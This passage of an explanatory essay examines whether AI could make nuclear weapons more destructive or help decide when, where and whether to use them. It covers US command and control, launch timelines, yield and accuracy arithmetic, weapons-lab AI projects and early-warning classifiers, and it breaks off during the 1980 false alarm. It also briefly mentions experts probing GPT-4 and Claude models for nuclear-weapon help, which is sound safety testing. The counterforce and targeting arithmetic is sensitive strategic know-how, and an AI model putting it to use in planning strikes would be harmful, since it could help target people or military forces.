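# Can AI help decide when, where and whether to use nuclear weapons?

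## The claim, and how a decision to use nuclear weapons is made

Nine states possess nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each also has a system of people, procedures, sensors and radio links through which leaders learn of threats, decide what to do and pass orders to the forces. Specialists call this system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Artificial intelligence (AI) could in principle be used in either the weapons or NC3. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) makes the same distinction.

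One position in the debate holds that AI adds little to the destructive power of nuclear arsenals but could assist decisions about when, where and whether to use them. The position is assembled here from parts that different people defend. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* comes closest to the part about decisions. It describes a hypothetical war with China in which American planners must judge how far they can push conventional strikes before China responds with nuclear ones, or how the United States might use nuclear weapons itself without setting off a general nuclear exchange, and it proposes an AI model to help with these judgements. There is less agreement about destructive power. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design,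 although designing warheads faster would not necessarily make them more powerful.

Whether AI can help depends largely on what "help" means. A tool may make nuclear use more effective, so that the order gets through and the warhead destroys its target. It may make the decision better founded, so that the leader acts on truer beliefs about what is happening and what will follow. Or it may make nuclear war less likely. The first two kinds of help can make nuclear war more likely. Software that located an opponent's hidden missile submarines would make an attack on them more effective and give the attacker's leader accurate information, but it could also raise the risk of war, because the opponent would have reason to fire before losing the submarines. Better information can also lead a leader to strike. The AI-assisted simulations that Leo Keay describes in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear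 War* suggest that limited nuclear use often stays limited. If that is correct, a leader who learned it might be more willing to use nuclear weapons first.

The opposing view is mostly about the risk of war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments will probably never hand launch decisions to machines, but that AI already makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. Someone could accept this and still think AI makes nuclear forces more effective.

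### Who may give the order

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, a power known as sole authority. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces its first formal statement to 1948, when the National Security Council adopted a paper reserving the decision to the president. The president need not consult anyone, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Sole authority also covers starting a nuclear war, since the United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. China has officially made that promise, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*

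Documents that Knight-Boyle assembles suggest that others settled much of the decision to use the atomic bomb, although President Truman insisted in his memoirs that the "final decision of where and when to use the atomic bomb" had been his. A directive of July 1945, which General Groves drafted and the Secretary of War approved, ordered the air commander to drop the first bomb on one of four listed cities as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. The timing therefore depended on the commander and the weather. Truman had not helped to draw up the list of targets, and even the choice to use the bomb came to him largely as an assumption in the first memorandum he read about it. Software could likewise come to settle most of a decision that one person has the authority to make.

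Other states divide the power differently. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, find that presidential systems tend to leave the decision to one person, with France and Russia closest to the American model. They find that the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan and Israel lean towards collective decisions, even where the prime minister holds the legal right. Russia's arrangement is less clear, however. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have access to the nuclear codes, and that outsiders do not know whether a launch needs all three. In China the authority may rest with the Central Military Commission or with its chairman alone. Pakistan's council must reach consensus, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*. Almost nothing is public about North Korea.

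Lewis and Tertrais also distinguish authority, the legal right to order a launch, from ability, the physical means of carrying one out. Ability rests much lower in the chain of command, with the crews who hold the keys. Every nuclear state except North Korea claims to require two people to act together at certain steps. The details that follow describe the American system, which is by far the best documented.

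### Where "when", "where" and "whether" sit

Shanahan sets out the five functions of nuclear command in US doctrine. Force management is assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces. Planning is writing and revising the plans for using the weapons. Situation monitoring is collecting and assessing information about forces, possible targets and events around the world. Decision-making is the review and consultation before an order, and force direction is carrying out the order, including an order to stop.

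People decide most of the "where" during planning, long before any crisis. As Knight-Boyle describes it, the president issues guidance on what the forces should achieve if deterrence fails. The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn this into increasingly specific instructions. Military planners then pick targets and choose weapons for them based on each weapon's yield (the energy of its explosion), range and accuracy, and on the target's size and hardness. Lawyers check the plans against the law of armed conflict. The result is a book of ready-made strike options that travels with the president. Planners keep revising it, for example by removing missile silos that Russia has dismantled and adding ones it has built. Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces, can also build a new option during a crisis, but it has time to do this only for strikes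 with a few weapons, not for strikes with hundreds against entirely new objectives.

When to use nuclear weapons depends on situation monitoring, because in the case that shaped the whole system, the decision comes when there is warning of an attack. Whether to use them is a question for decision-making. Force direction and force management carry out a decision already made, so AI there would affect how effectively it is carried out far more than the judgement behind it.

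The functions are less distinct in practice than this sorting suggests. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that they will blur together in a crisis. The Pentagon has also used more than one list. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, quotes five functions from its 2022 review of nuclear policy, including "adaptive nuclear planning", the rapid tailoring of options to events. The more planning happens during a crisis, the less the choice of targets is settled in advance, and the more software can shape that choice while the president waits.

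### Why the clock matters

Deterrence is the strategy of preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would suffer unacceptable damage in retaliation. It works only if the opponent expects retaliation even after a surprise attack and with leaders dead or cut off. Nuclear weapons must therefore meet what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement: they must always be usable when the president orders it, and must never go off by accident or without that order. Sending orders faster helps with "always" and adding a check helps with "never", but each can make the other requirement harder to meet.

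Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. The World Economic Forum (2018) warns that a side that loses this ability, or thinks it might lose it, may build new weapons or decide to strike first. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers are the forces most likely to survive a counterforce attack, which targets the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities or economy. They survive because they are hard to find, so Shanahan counts AI that could reliably find them among the most destabilising uses of the technology.

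Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. It appeals to countries with missiles in fixed silos because the silos cannot be hidden, and a country that waits may lose the missiles. Blair (2007) wrote that the United States and Russia had both geared their command systems to this option for decades, and described the process as going to war by checklist. Some writers use "launch under attack" for the same thing, while Hays uses it only for a launch after the first detonations. A country can also ride out the whole attack and then respond. The United States deliberately does not say which of these it would do. Critics say the option to launch on warning pushes a president towards firing on a mistaken warning, and there have been several mistaken warnings. Defenders answer, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the president remains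 free to wait and that an opponent facing both possibilities is better deterred.

### One decision, minute by minute

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) worked out how the steps would run if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States. In the table, NORAD is the joint US-Canadian aerospace warning command.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket plumes |
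| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report their confidence in an attack: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and bring advisers into a conference call |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted points of impact |
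| 10–17 | The president hears updates, may consult others, and decides |
| 17–17.5 | The president tells the Pentagon war room which option to carry out and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The war room formats and transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order's codes, set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate in the United States |

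On this timetable the president gets a one-minute briefing and then has about seven minutes to deliberate. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say the president would have under ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative estimates two or three minutes at best. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, gives a larger figure of 18 to 28 minutes, but this also has to cover detection, assessment and the conference call. It is the incoming missiles' flight time of about thirty minutes, minus the time needed to launch a response, which is two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. Missiles fired from a submarine near the coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, when on Blair's schedule the president would still be deliberating.

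Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, explain that the American system raises an alert only when two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat. Yet in Blair's timetable the call to the president can come several minutes before the ground radars detect anything, and Hays says that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Despite the formal rule, then, corroboration may arrive during the deliberation instead of before it. Getting it three or four minutes earlier would increase the time available for human deliberation by half.

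The account above covers the case in which the military wakes the president. The political scientist Peter Feaver, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, contrasts this with the case in which the president wakes the military. In the second case, no missiles are in the air. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, says it would most likely arise in a crisis or a regional war with a nuclear-armed opponent. He would first ask whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. If they were not, he would want to talk with the president before anything else happened. The steps from order to launch are the same in both cases, but in the second, deliberation can last days or weeks.

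A president with seven minutes to decide can use only what someone has prepared, tested and decided to trust beforehand. In a war over Taiwan that has been going badly for a month, a staff could question a model repeatedly, check its answers and argue about them. The examples that the Heritage Foundation and Keay give are of this slower kind. If AI can help decide whether to use nuclear weapons, it is in decisions like these, where there is time to question it.

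### Which kind of AI, and how much of the decision

"AI" covers programs that work in different ways. One kind, rule-based software, follows instructions written by programmers. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that its results are consistent and replicable, because the same input always gives the same output. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile-warning systems rely on rule-based software to recognise a launch and track its trajectory before passing the information to human operators. Such software suits situation monitoring and force direction, where it can assemble the coded launch message once the president has chosen. It handles poorly any event that its programmers did not foresee.

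A machine learning program learns patterns from examples instead of following written rules. It works well on sensor data, where there is too much for people to look at and the patterns are hard to put into words. For example, it can pick out a mobile launcher in satellite images or detect that a component is about to fail. Mishra and Reiner describe a NORAD system called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 sensors, previously held in separate systems, into a single picture. Machine learning therefore bears mainly on "when" and "where", through monitoring and planning, with maintenance a lesser use under force management. Its output is an estimate, and the program's designers may be unable to explain how it was reached.

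Large language models (LLMs) are trained on text, and they answer questions and reason in words. They could help with planning and decision-making by summarising intelligence reports, comparing strike options or setting out how an opponent might interpret a given move. Of these kinds of AI, only LLMs can discuss whether a strike would be wise. In the work that Keay describes for RUSI, a model receives military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, has to weigh escalation against restraint explicitly, and plays through a crisis hundreds of times under varying conditions. This produces a range of possible courses, which Keay presents as something to explore and not as a forecast. Shanahan judged in September 2025 that LLMs were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in support of nuclear decisions. The models have become much more capable since, which has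 done more to reduce their brittleness than their opacity.

It is hard to establish how much of this is already in place, partly because so much is secret and partly because sources differ on what counts as AI. Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI was under way. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based warning software as AI, and by that definition AI has been in these systems for decades.

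Software of any kind can take over more or less of the decision. Its smallest role is to sort data, for instance by filtering clutter out of radar returns. A larger role is to predict where and when a missile will land, and a still larger one is to propose options. Saltini and colleagues note that command centres already have programs that show leaders under time pressure their options and their consequences. Software might also recommend one of the options, which is now the job of the head of Strategic Command. All of this is decision support, because a person still decides. Delegation goes further and gives a machine the authority to order or carry out a launch without a further human decision. The claim about AI and nuclear decisions does not extend to delegation, and several governments have pledged to keep humans in control.

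Some steps short of delegation still shape the decision, though. A filter determines which signals reach a person, and a list of options limits the choices presented to them. This was true before anyone proposed AI for the task. President Carter complained that the war plans in the briefcase were too dense for a quick decision, and officials reduced them to a short list of choices, which a later military aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president may ask for an option that is not on the list, if there is time to prepare it.

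## Whether AI can make nuclear weapons more destructive

"Destructive" can refer to the yield of one weapon, its yield per kilogram, the damage a whole arsenal could do, or the chance that a warhead destroys a given target. The average American weapon has a much lower yield than it did in the late 1950s but a much better chance of destroying a buried missile silo. The claim that AI adds little to destructive power could therefore be true by one of these measures and false by another.

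### Yield, and yield per kilogram

*Kilotons per kilogram* (Wellerstein, 2013) explains that by the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could make a single bomb about as powerful as they liked if they accepted the weight. The Soviet Tsar Bomba weighed 27,000 kilograms and had a maximum yield of 100 megatons. A commenter on the article cites a 1956 memorandum in which Andrei Sakharov and two other Soviet physicists estimated what a 1,000-megaton device would involve. American officials looked into bombs of 50 to 100 megatons and concluded that their weight and width made them very unattractive. A state that can already build such weapons does not need AI to build a bigger one.

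Yield per kilogram is a better measure of a designer's skill, because a missile or aircraft can carry only so much weight. TNT releases a millionth of a kiloton per kilogram. The Hiroshima bomb weighed 4,400 kilograms and produced 15 kilotons, or about 0.003 kilotons per kilogram. The weapon designer Theodore Taylor, whom Wellerstein quotes, wrote in 1987 that the best strategic warheads had reached about 6 kilotons per kilogram, which was probably close to the practical limit. A kilogram of fission fuel releases 17 kilotons if all of it reacts, and a kilogram of fusion fuel releases 50, but a weapon blows itself apart before all its fuel reacts, and much of its weight is not fuel. Only a handful of weapons came near Taylor's figure, and the closest in the American stockpile was the Mk-41, a 25-megaton bomb of the early 1960s.

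The limit on yield per kilogram is not exact. In 1961 American officials were confident that they could build a 100-megaton weapon weighing 13,600 kilograms, or more than 7 kilotons per kilogram. A year later, after more tests, they thought they might get 50 megatons from 4,500 kilograms, or 11 kilotons per kilogram. The United States built neither weapon. Wellerstein puts the warheads still in the US stockpile at between 0.1 and 3 kilotons per kilogram, so in theory a better designer, human or machine, could improve on them.

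There are two reasons to doubt that AI could greatly increase a warhead's yield for its weight. First, the highest yield-to-weight ratios belong to very heavy bombs, and designers have never come close to them in a warhead small enough to share a missile with several others. Second, the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, after more than 1,000 tests, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. AI can learn from the records of those tests, but if a design were far from anything in them, a government would have to rely on simulation alone for its deterrent or start testing again.

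### How damage grows with yield

Even a large gain in yield would add less damage than the number suggests. An explosion spreads its energy through a volume, so the distance at which the blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the yield, a rule that von Hippel (2023), in *Should Nuclear Weapons Be Made Less Lethal?*, takes from the US government's standard handbook. The area inside that distance grows with the square of the radius:

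radius ∝ yield^(1/3), so area ∝ yield^(2/3)

Doubling the yield therefore adds about 26% to the radius and 59% to the area. Von Hippel applies the rule to Hiroshima, where the bomb flattened and burned about five square miles. A 200-kiloton warhead, close to today's American average, has about 13 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and would destroy about 30 square miles, six times as much.

By the same rule, an AI-designed warhead that achieved the 11 kilotons per kilogram American officials hoped for in 1962 would destroy about 50% more area than the best weapons ever built, at the same weight. A bomb made entirely of fusion fuel, all of which reacted, is impossible, but it would destroy about four times as much area as those weapons. The energy in the fuel sets that limit, so better design cannot raise it while the weapon works by fission and fusion. Current warheads have more to gain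 because they yield less per kilogram than the best weapons did. Raising one from 3 kilotons per kilogram to 6 would add 59% to its blast area, and raising one from 2 to 6 would roughly double it.

A state can destroy more area by blast if it divides the same total yield among smaller warheads. A 100-kiloton warhead covers about 0.215 times the blast area of a one-megaton warhead, so ten of them cover about 2.15 times as much, provided their blast areas do not overlap. Dividing the yield has little or no advantage for starting fires, because heat weakens with the square of the distance, so the area it can ignite in clear air grows roughly in proportion to yield. Von Hippel estimates that the area burned could be twice the area destroyed by blast.

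Yields fell partly because several small warheads have an advantage over one large one. The average American yield peaked in 1957, von Hippel writes, and designers then turned to lighter warheads so that one missile or bomber could attack several targets hundreds of kilometres apart. By the 1970s the average had settled at about 200 kilotons, and the Russian average was similar. Wellerstein notes that every American warhead that yields between 100 kilotons and a megaton and weighs under 1,000 kilograms dates from after 1962. Yields also fell because accuracy improved. Early bombers and missiles often missed by a long way, and planners were not always sure where their targets were. A very large explosion made up for both problems.

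### Accuracy in place of yield

Against a city, a warhead that lands a few hundred metres off does about the same damage. Against a missile silo that engineers have built to withstand enormous pressure, the miss distance matters more than anything else. Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. Call this c, and call r the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. A common approximation for the chance that one working warhead destroys it is:

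P = 1 − 0.5^((r/c)²)

Only the ratio of the destructive radius (r) to the miss distance (c) matters here, so halving c has the same effect as doubling r. Because r grows with the cube root of yield, doubling it takes eight times the yield.

The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* puts an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 at about 9%. The table starts with this figure, and the rest follows from the formula.

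| Miss distance | Chance of destroying the silo | Yield needed for the same chance at the old accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As in 1985 | 9% | As in 1985 |
| Half | 31% | 8 times as much |
| A quarter | 78% | 64 times as much |

The formula assumes that the attacker knows exactly where the silo is. The defender can also reduce r by strengthening the silo. Leitenberg (2026), in a study of American counterforce weapons first written in 1985, points out that this can cancel the benefit of a given accuracy and yield.

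Governments have taken accuracy seriously, as the arithmetic suggests they should. In the autumn of 1977, the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system. According to Bunn and Tsipis, simplified calculations then showed that this improvement would let Soviet missiles destroy most of the American land-based force in a first strike, realising US planners' worst fears.

The United States has made similar improvements to its own weapons. Its older nuclear bombs landed 110 to 170 metres from the target in test drops, too far to threaten underground targets without a very large yield, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *General Confirms Enhanced Targeting Capabilities of B61-12 Nuclear Bomb*. The Air Force added a guided tail kit, and congressional auditors quoted in the Federation's *B61 LEP* expected it to let a smaller explosion produce the same effects.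 Kristensen's *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* describes a new fuze, the part that sets when the warhead detonates, which made the Navy's W76 far better at destroying hard targets. Against buried targets, a weapon that explodes a little below ground is equivalent to one with 15 to 25 times the yield at the surface, according to the National Academies' *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005).

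Whether any of this makes the weapons more destructive depends on what they are for. It does for a planner who wants to destroy an opponent's silos. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that accuracy has made a disarming strike far more feasible than in the Cold War. Their 2006 model of an American first strike on Russia, the hardest case they could choose, suggested that even the large Russian arsenal might not survive.

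Greater accuracy can mean less destruction for people who live near the targets. Lieber and Press write that accurate nuclear weapons allow strikes with almost no radioactive fallout and far fewer deaths. Von Hippel cites Steven Younger, a former weapon designer, who argued that warheads of about 10 kilotons could destroy 90% of the targets that need a nuclear weapon. But more than 98% of the warheads on US ballistic missiles still have fixed yields of 90 to 455 kilotons. Von Hippel estimates that one 200-kiloton explosion over the Russian General Staff building in Moscow would kill more than a quarter of a million civilians.

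It is clearer to call accuracy a gain in effectiveness and to use "destructive power" only for the damage that weapons do. If the term also includes accuracy, there is good reason to doubt the first half of the claim, since AI could plausibly improve the odds against particular targets, especially by finding hidden or moving ones. But this would also help decide where to strike, which the second half of the claim already covers.

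### What the weapons laboratories do with AI

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, builds and maintains American warheads. Its three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, have used machine learning for years. In 2019, Lawrence Livermore set up a project called Vidya to make the design process more efficient and inform decisions about the stockpile.

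In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, by then on a classified network, was running OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The laboratory listed studies of how plutonium ages among the machine's uses, and the NNSA's acting head spoke of using AI to analyse diagnostic data and design experiments. Much of this work makes up for the end of nuclear testing. Joshua Keating, a journalist who visited Los Alamos for Vox in January 2026, explains in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026) that scientists use the model to work with programs that simulate nuclear explosions. Gary Grider, who runs the laboratory's high-performance computing, told Keating that they can give a simulated weapon "the disease that we want" and then blow it up a thousand different ways. The aim is to learn whether an old warhead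 would still work.

Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, also wants to improve the weapons. His examples in Vox are a high explosive that does not go off when dropped, ingredients that are less toxic to handle, and parts that are cheaper, easier and safer to make.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a much larger effort, by executive order in November 2025 to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and equip them with AI. Seven of its 26 published challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. Three of these aim to detect a nuclear or radiological attack, trace radioactive material to its source, and spot signs of illicit nuclear activity. The other four concern the arsenal. AI would search decades of test results, some still on film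 or in handwritten notes, and help schedule and steer experiments. It would also speed up safety planning at hazardous production sites and improve the handover from weapon designers to manufacturers. Much of the rest of Genesis is civilian. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reports that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects in areas such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

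The first hardware from Genesis is Aires Tide, an 11-foot cone that measures the heat and vibration a warhead would undergo on the way to its target. Engineers used AI to design its internal structure, place its sensors and improve its resistance to heat and stress, and then 3D-printed the shell in under six days. In its June announcement, the NNSA (2026) said the process was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* says it took five months instead of about two years, which is closer to five times faster. Either would be a large saving, but Sandia describes Aires Tide as only a concept demonstrator, not something for production, and the version it dropped from a balloon on 19 May was half-size. The NNSA says its May test drops were from 32,000 feet, and a fall from that height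 is much gentler than the return of a long-range missile's warhead from space.

In July the NNSA (2026) presented plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision, to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028. According to Vox, one is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. The NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said they would cut the time for discovery "from months to minutes".

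None of these announcements and reports mentions a gain in yield, but this is weak evidence because a government would probably keep such a gain secret. The stated aims are more informative. Williams (2026), in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, wants AI to improve warhead designs, discover new materials and speed up production, and calls for weapons that are "prompt, precise, and proportional". David Beck, then the nominee to run the NNSA's weapons programmes, listed similar aims to the Senate in October 2025: discovering materials, optimising designs and improving manufacturing. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the seven warhead programmes Beck described include a low-yield warhead for a new submarine-launched cruise missile. AI might well produce better warheads by these standards, as Shanahan expects, without producing more powerful ones.

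### Production, delivery and new nuclear states

The speed and cost of building warheads most directly affect the damage a whole arsenal could do. Ten per cent more warheads can cover ten per cent more area, while ten per cent more yield covers less than seven per cent more. If AI made warheads much cheaper and quicker to build, it could add to an arsenal's destructive power without changing any designs. A build-up is also less constrained now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, has ended.

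It is too early to say that AI is having this effect. Aires Tide is a shell full of instruments, whereas a warhead also needs a plutonium core, which Los Alamos has only recently resumed making. Printing a cone in six days does not show that the laboratory can make plutonium parts any faster, though the Genesis work on safety planning and the handover from design to production might eventually help.

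The size of the existing arsenal matters too. In 1963 officials told Robert McNamara, then US defence secretary, that a nuclear war would kill tens of millions of people in both the United States and the Soviet Union, whichever side struck first. A country with an arsenal on that scale would gain little against cities by adding warheads. More warheads would be more useful to a country like North Korea, or to any state that wanted to destroy hundreds of missile silos.

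Williams denies that the United States is in an arms race and argues that the ability to field "bespoke" nuclear weapons quickly would discourage rivals from introducing new ones. Rivals may see it differently. Lieber and Press, who support American counterforce weapons, accept that efforts to neutralise other countries' deterrents inherently threaten those countries. John Harvey, a former senior Pentagon official quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, thought fear of a pre-emptive attack had already risen somewhat, but found it hard to know whether more such weapons would push an opponent to launch hastily. If rivals respond by building more weapons, AI will have indirectly added to the world's destructive power.

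New delivery systems matter less to the claim that AI can make nuclear weapons more destructive. A vehicle that withstands heat better or evades defences makes the weapon more effective, because the warhead is more likely to arrive and work, but it doesn't make the explosion larger. However, if AI made delivery vehicles lighter, a missile could carry more warheads and the arsenal could cover more area. Aires Tide is at most a first step towards that.

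States without nuclear weapons are a different case, because a first bomb takes them from no nuclear destructive power to roughly the scale of Hiroshima. AI developers have taken seriously the possibility that their models could help build one. OpenAI gave nuclear specialists early access to GPT-4 to look for dangerous capabilities, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). The NNSA later tested several of Anthropic's Claude models and helped the company build a filter for nuclear conversations, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*.

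Today's models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, so the results of those early tests offer little reassurance. A better reason for doubt is that knowledge is not the main obstacle to building a bomb. The basic science is 80 years old, and North Korea built a bomb without help from AI. Most of the Manhattan Project was industrial work to enrich uranium and produce plutonium, and the physicist Niels Bohr had doubted that the United States could manage it without turning the whole country into a factory. A government starting today still needs the plants, the material and years of work that are hard to hide. AI could shorten the engineering, which might matter a good deal to a determined state with some industry of its own. More countries would then have nuclear weapons, which is a serious danger even if no existing arsenal becomes more destructive.

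## When: warning of attack and the time to decide

A leader deciding when to use nuclear weapons may have to judge whether an attack is under way and how long it is safe to wait before responding. A leader considering a first strike may also ask when it would have the most effect, for instance while an opponent's mobile missiles are still at their bases. Most work on AI in early warning is about recognising an attack. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 are test cases for judging how much a better program would have helped.

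### How satellites and radars produce a warning

When infrared satellites detect a rocket's heat, the American system compares it with the heat signatures of earlier launches. Ground radars then provide a second, independent detection. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, call this an important cross-check, because the two kinds of sensor depend on different physics. A large fire might set off a heat sensor, but it would not produce a radar track that climbs towards the United States.

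The satellites have to be sensitive enough to miss no launch, so they also detect many harmless events. Hart and Goldwater, both US senators, counted the conferences that duty officers held to evaluate the detections. In 1979 the officers held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. They called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, only four times in those 18 months. They had never called a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

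Telling real launches from false alarms has not become easier. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, or about five real launches a month. Better satellites alone will not solve the problem. John Stengel, a director at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

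Countries also differ in how they handle unchecked warnings. In the United States, analysts at NORAD try to confirm a detection before it goes to political leaders. In Russia, the system automatically warns the leadership, and the duty officer can use a separate channel to argue for blocking the warning, according to Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. A classifier's false report of a missile would therefore reach leaders faster in Russia, unless the officer objected in time.

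### What machine learning could add

A classifier is a program that sorts data into categories, in this case "missile" and "not a missile". Northrop Grumman has been developing one for the Space Force under the name False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It learns from real recordings and uses dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude.

In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, Sodders writes, the method cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events. If it did as well in daily use, operators would have about 240 false tracks for each real one instead of 1,200. The perfect score on real events is harder to interpret, because Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. If they were as rare as in daily operations, the trial included only about 80 of them. A program that misses one real missile in 50 would still have about a one-in-five chance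 of catching all 80.

It is also unclear whether operators would see the tracks that the software rejects. Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed the project, wanted fewer false events to reach them. Stengel says the software will mark a track as doubtful and still present it to the operator, who decides. Operators who see every track can correct a wrong rejection, but they have just as many tracks to look at. Hiding the rejected tracks would save them work, but they could not notice a missile that the software had dismissed.

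The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025, but it is unclear whether it did. It has accepted other new software for processing missile-warning data, called FORGE, which a warning squadron in Colorado took over in September 2025, according to Space Operations Command. Space Systems Command credits FORGE with faster detection and longer tracking but does not attribute either to machine learning. Some of the speed that people hope to get from AI may come from replacing old software with newer, ordinary software.

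Machine learning could also combine data from many sensors. Hruby and Miller suggest comparing the heat of a suspected launch with that of earlier launches from the same place, then adding other intelligence that might support or refute the warning. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that looks to industry for new technology, asked companies for software that would do this on a large scale. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the software should merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports. It should show results within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two, and attach a confidence score to each alert.

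This is a request to industry, not a working system, and it covers space and missile threats in general rather than just nuclear warning. But the DIU wants the alerts to support "automated workflows" as well as human analysts, so an alert could go straight to another machine.

A program might also learn what normal sensor readings look like and flag equipment that produces abnormal ones. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes this as especially useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. This would help only if the program were monitoring the part that failed.

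### Would a better classifier have caught the false alarms?

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a mass attack on the United States. The sensors were working properly, but simulated data had entered the live system by mistake, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the error to a technician who loaded a training tape of a large Soviet attack, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* attributes it to routine testing of an overworked computer system.

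A better classifier would probably not have caught this, because the data was meant to look like an attack. It might even have made things worse. Nobody has recordings of a real mass nuclear attack, so a classifier would have to learn from simulations, and it might have labeled this one an attack with high confidence. The people involved had reason to doubt the warning because tension between the two countries was low and the radar sites reported no missiles. Ordinary software could have made the radar check by tracing each warning back to a sensor reading. NORAD chose a simpler remedy and built a separate site for testing.

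The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at about 2:26 a.m., when a display at Strategic Air Command, the headquarters of the American bomber force, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Next, a display at the Pentagon showed missiles from submarines.

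Hart and Goldwater trace all of this to one faulty circuit in the equipment that turned NORAD's analysis into messages. A GAO witness told Congress in 1985 that the chip cost 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages with zeros in the place for the number of attacking missiles, and the circuit changed some of the zeros to 2s at random.

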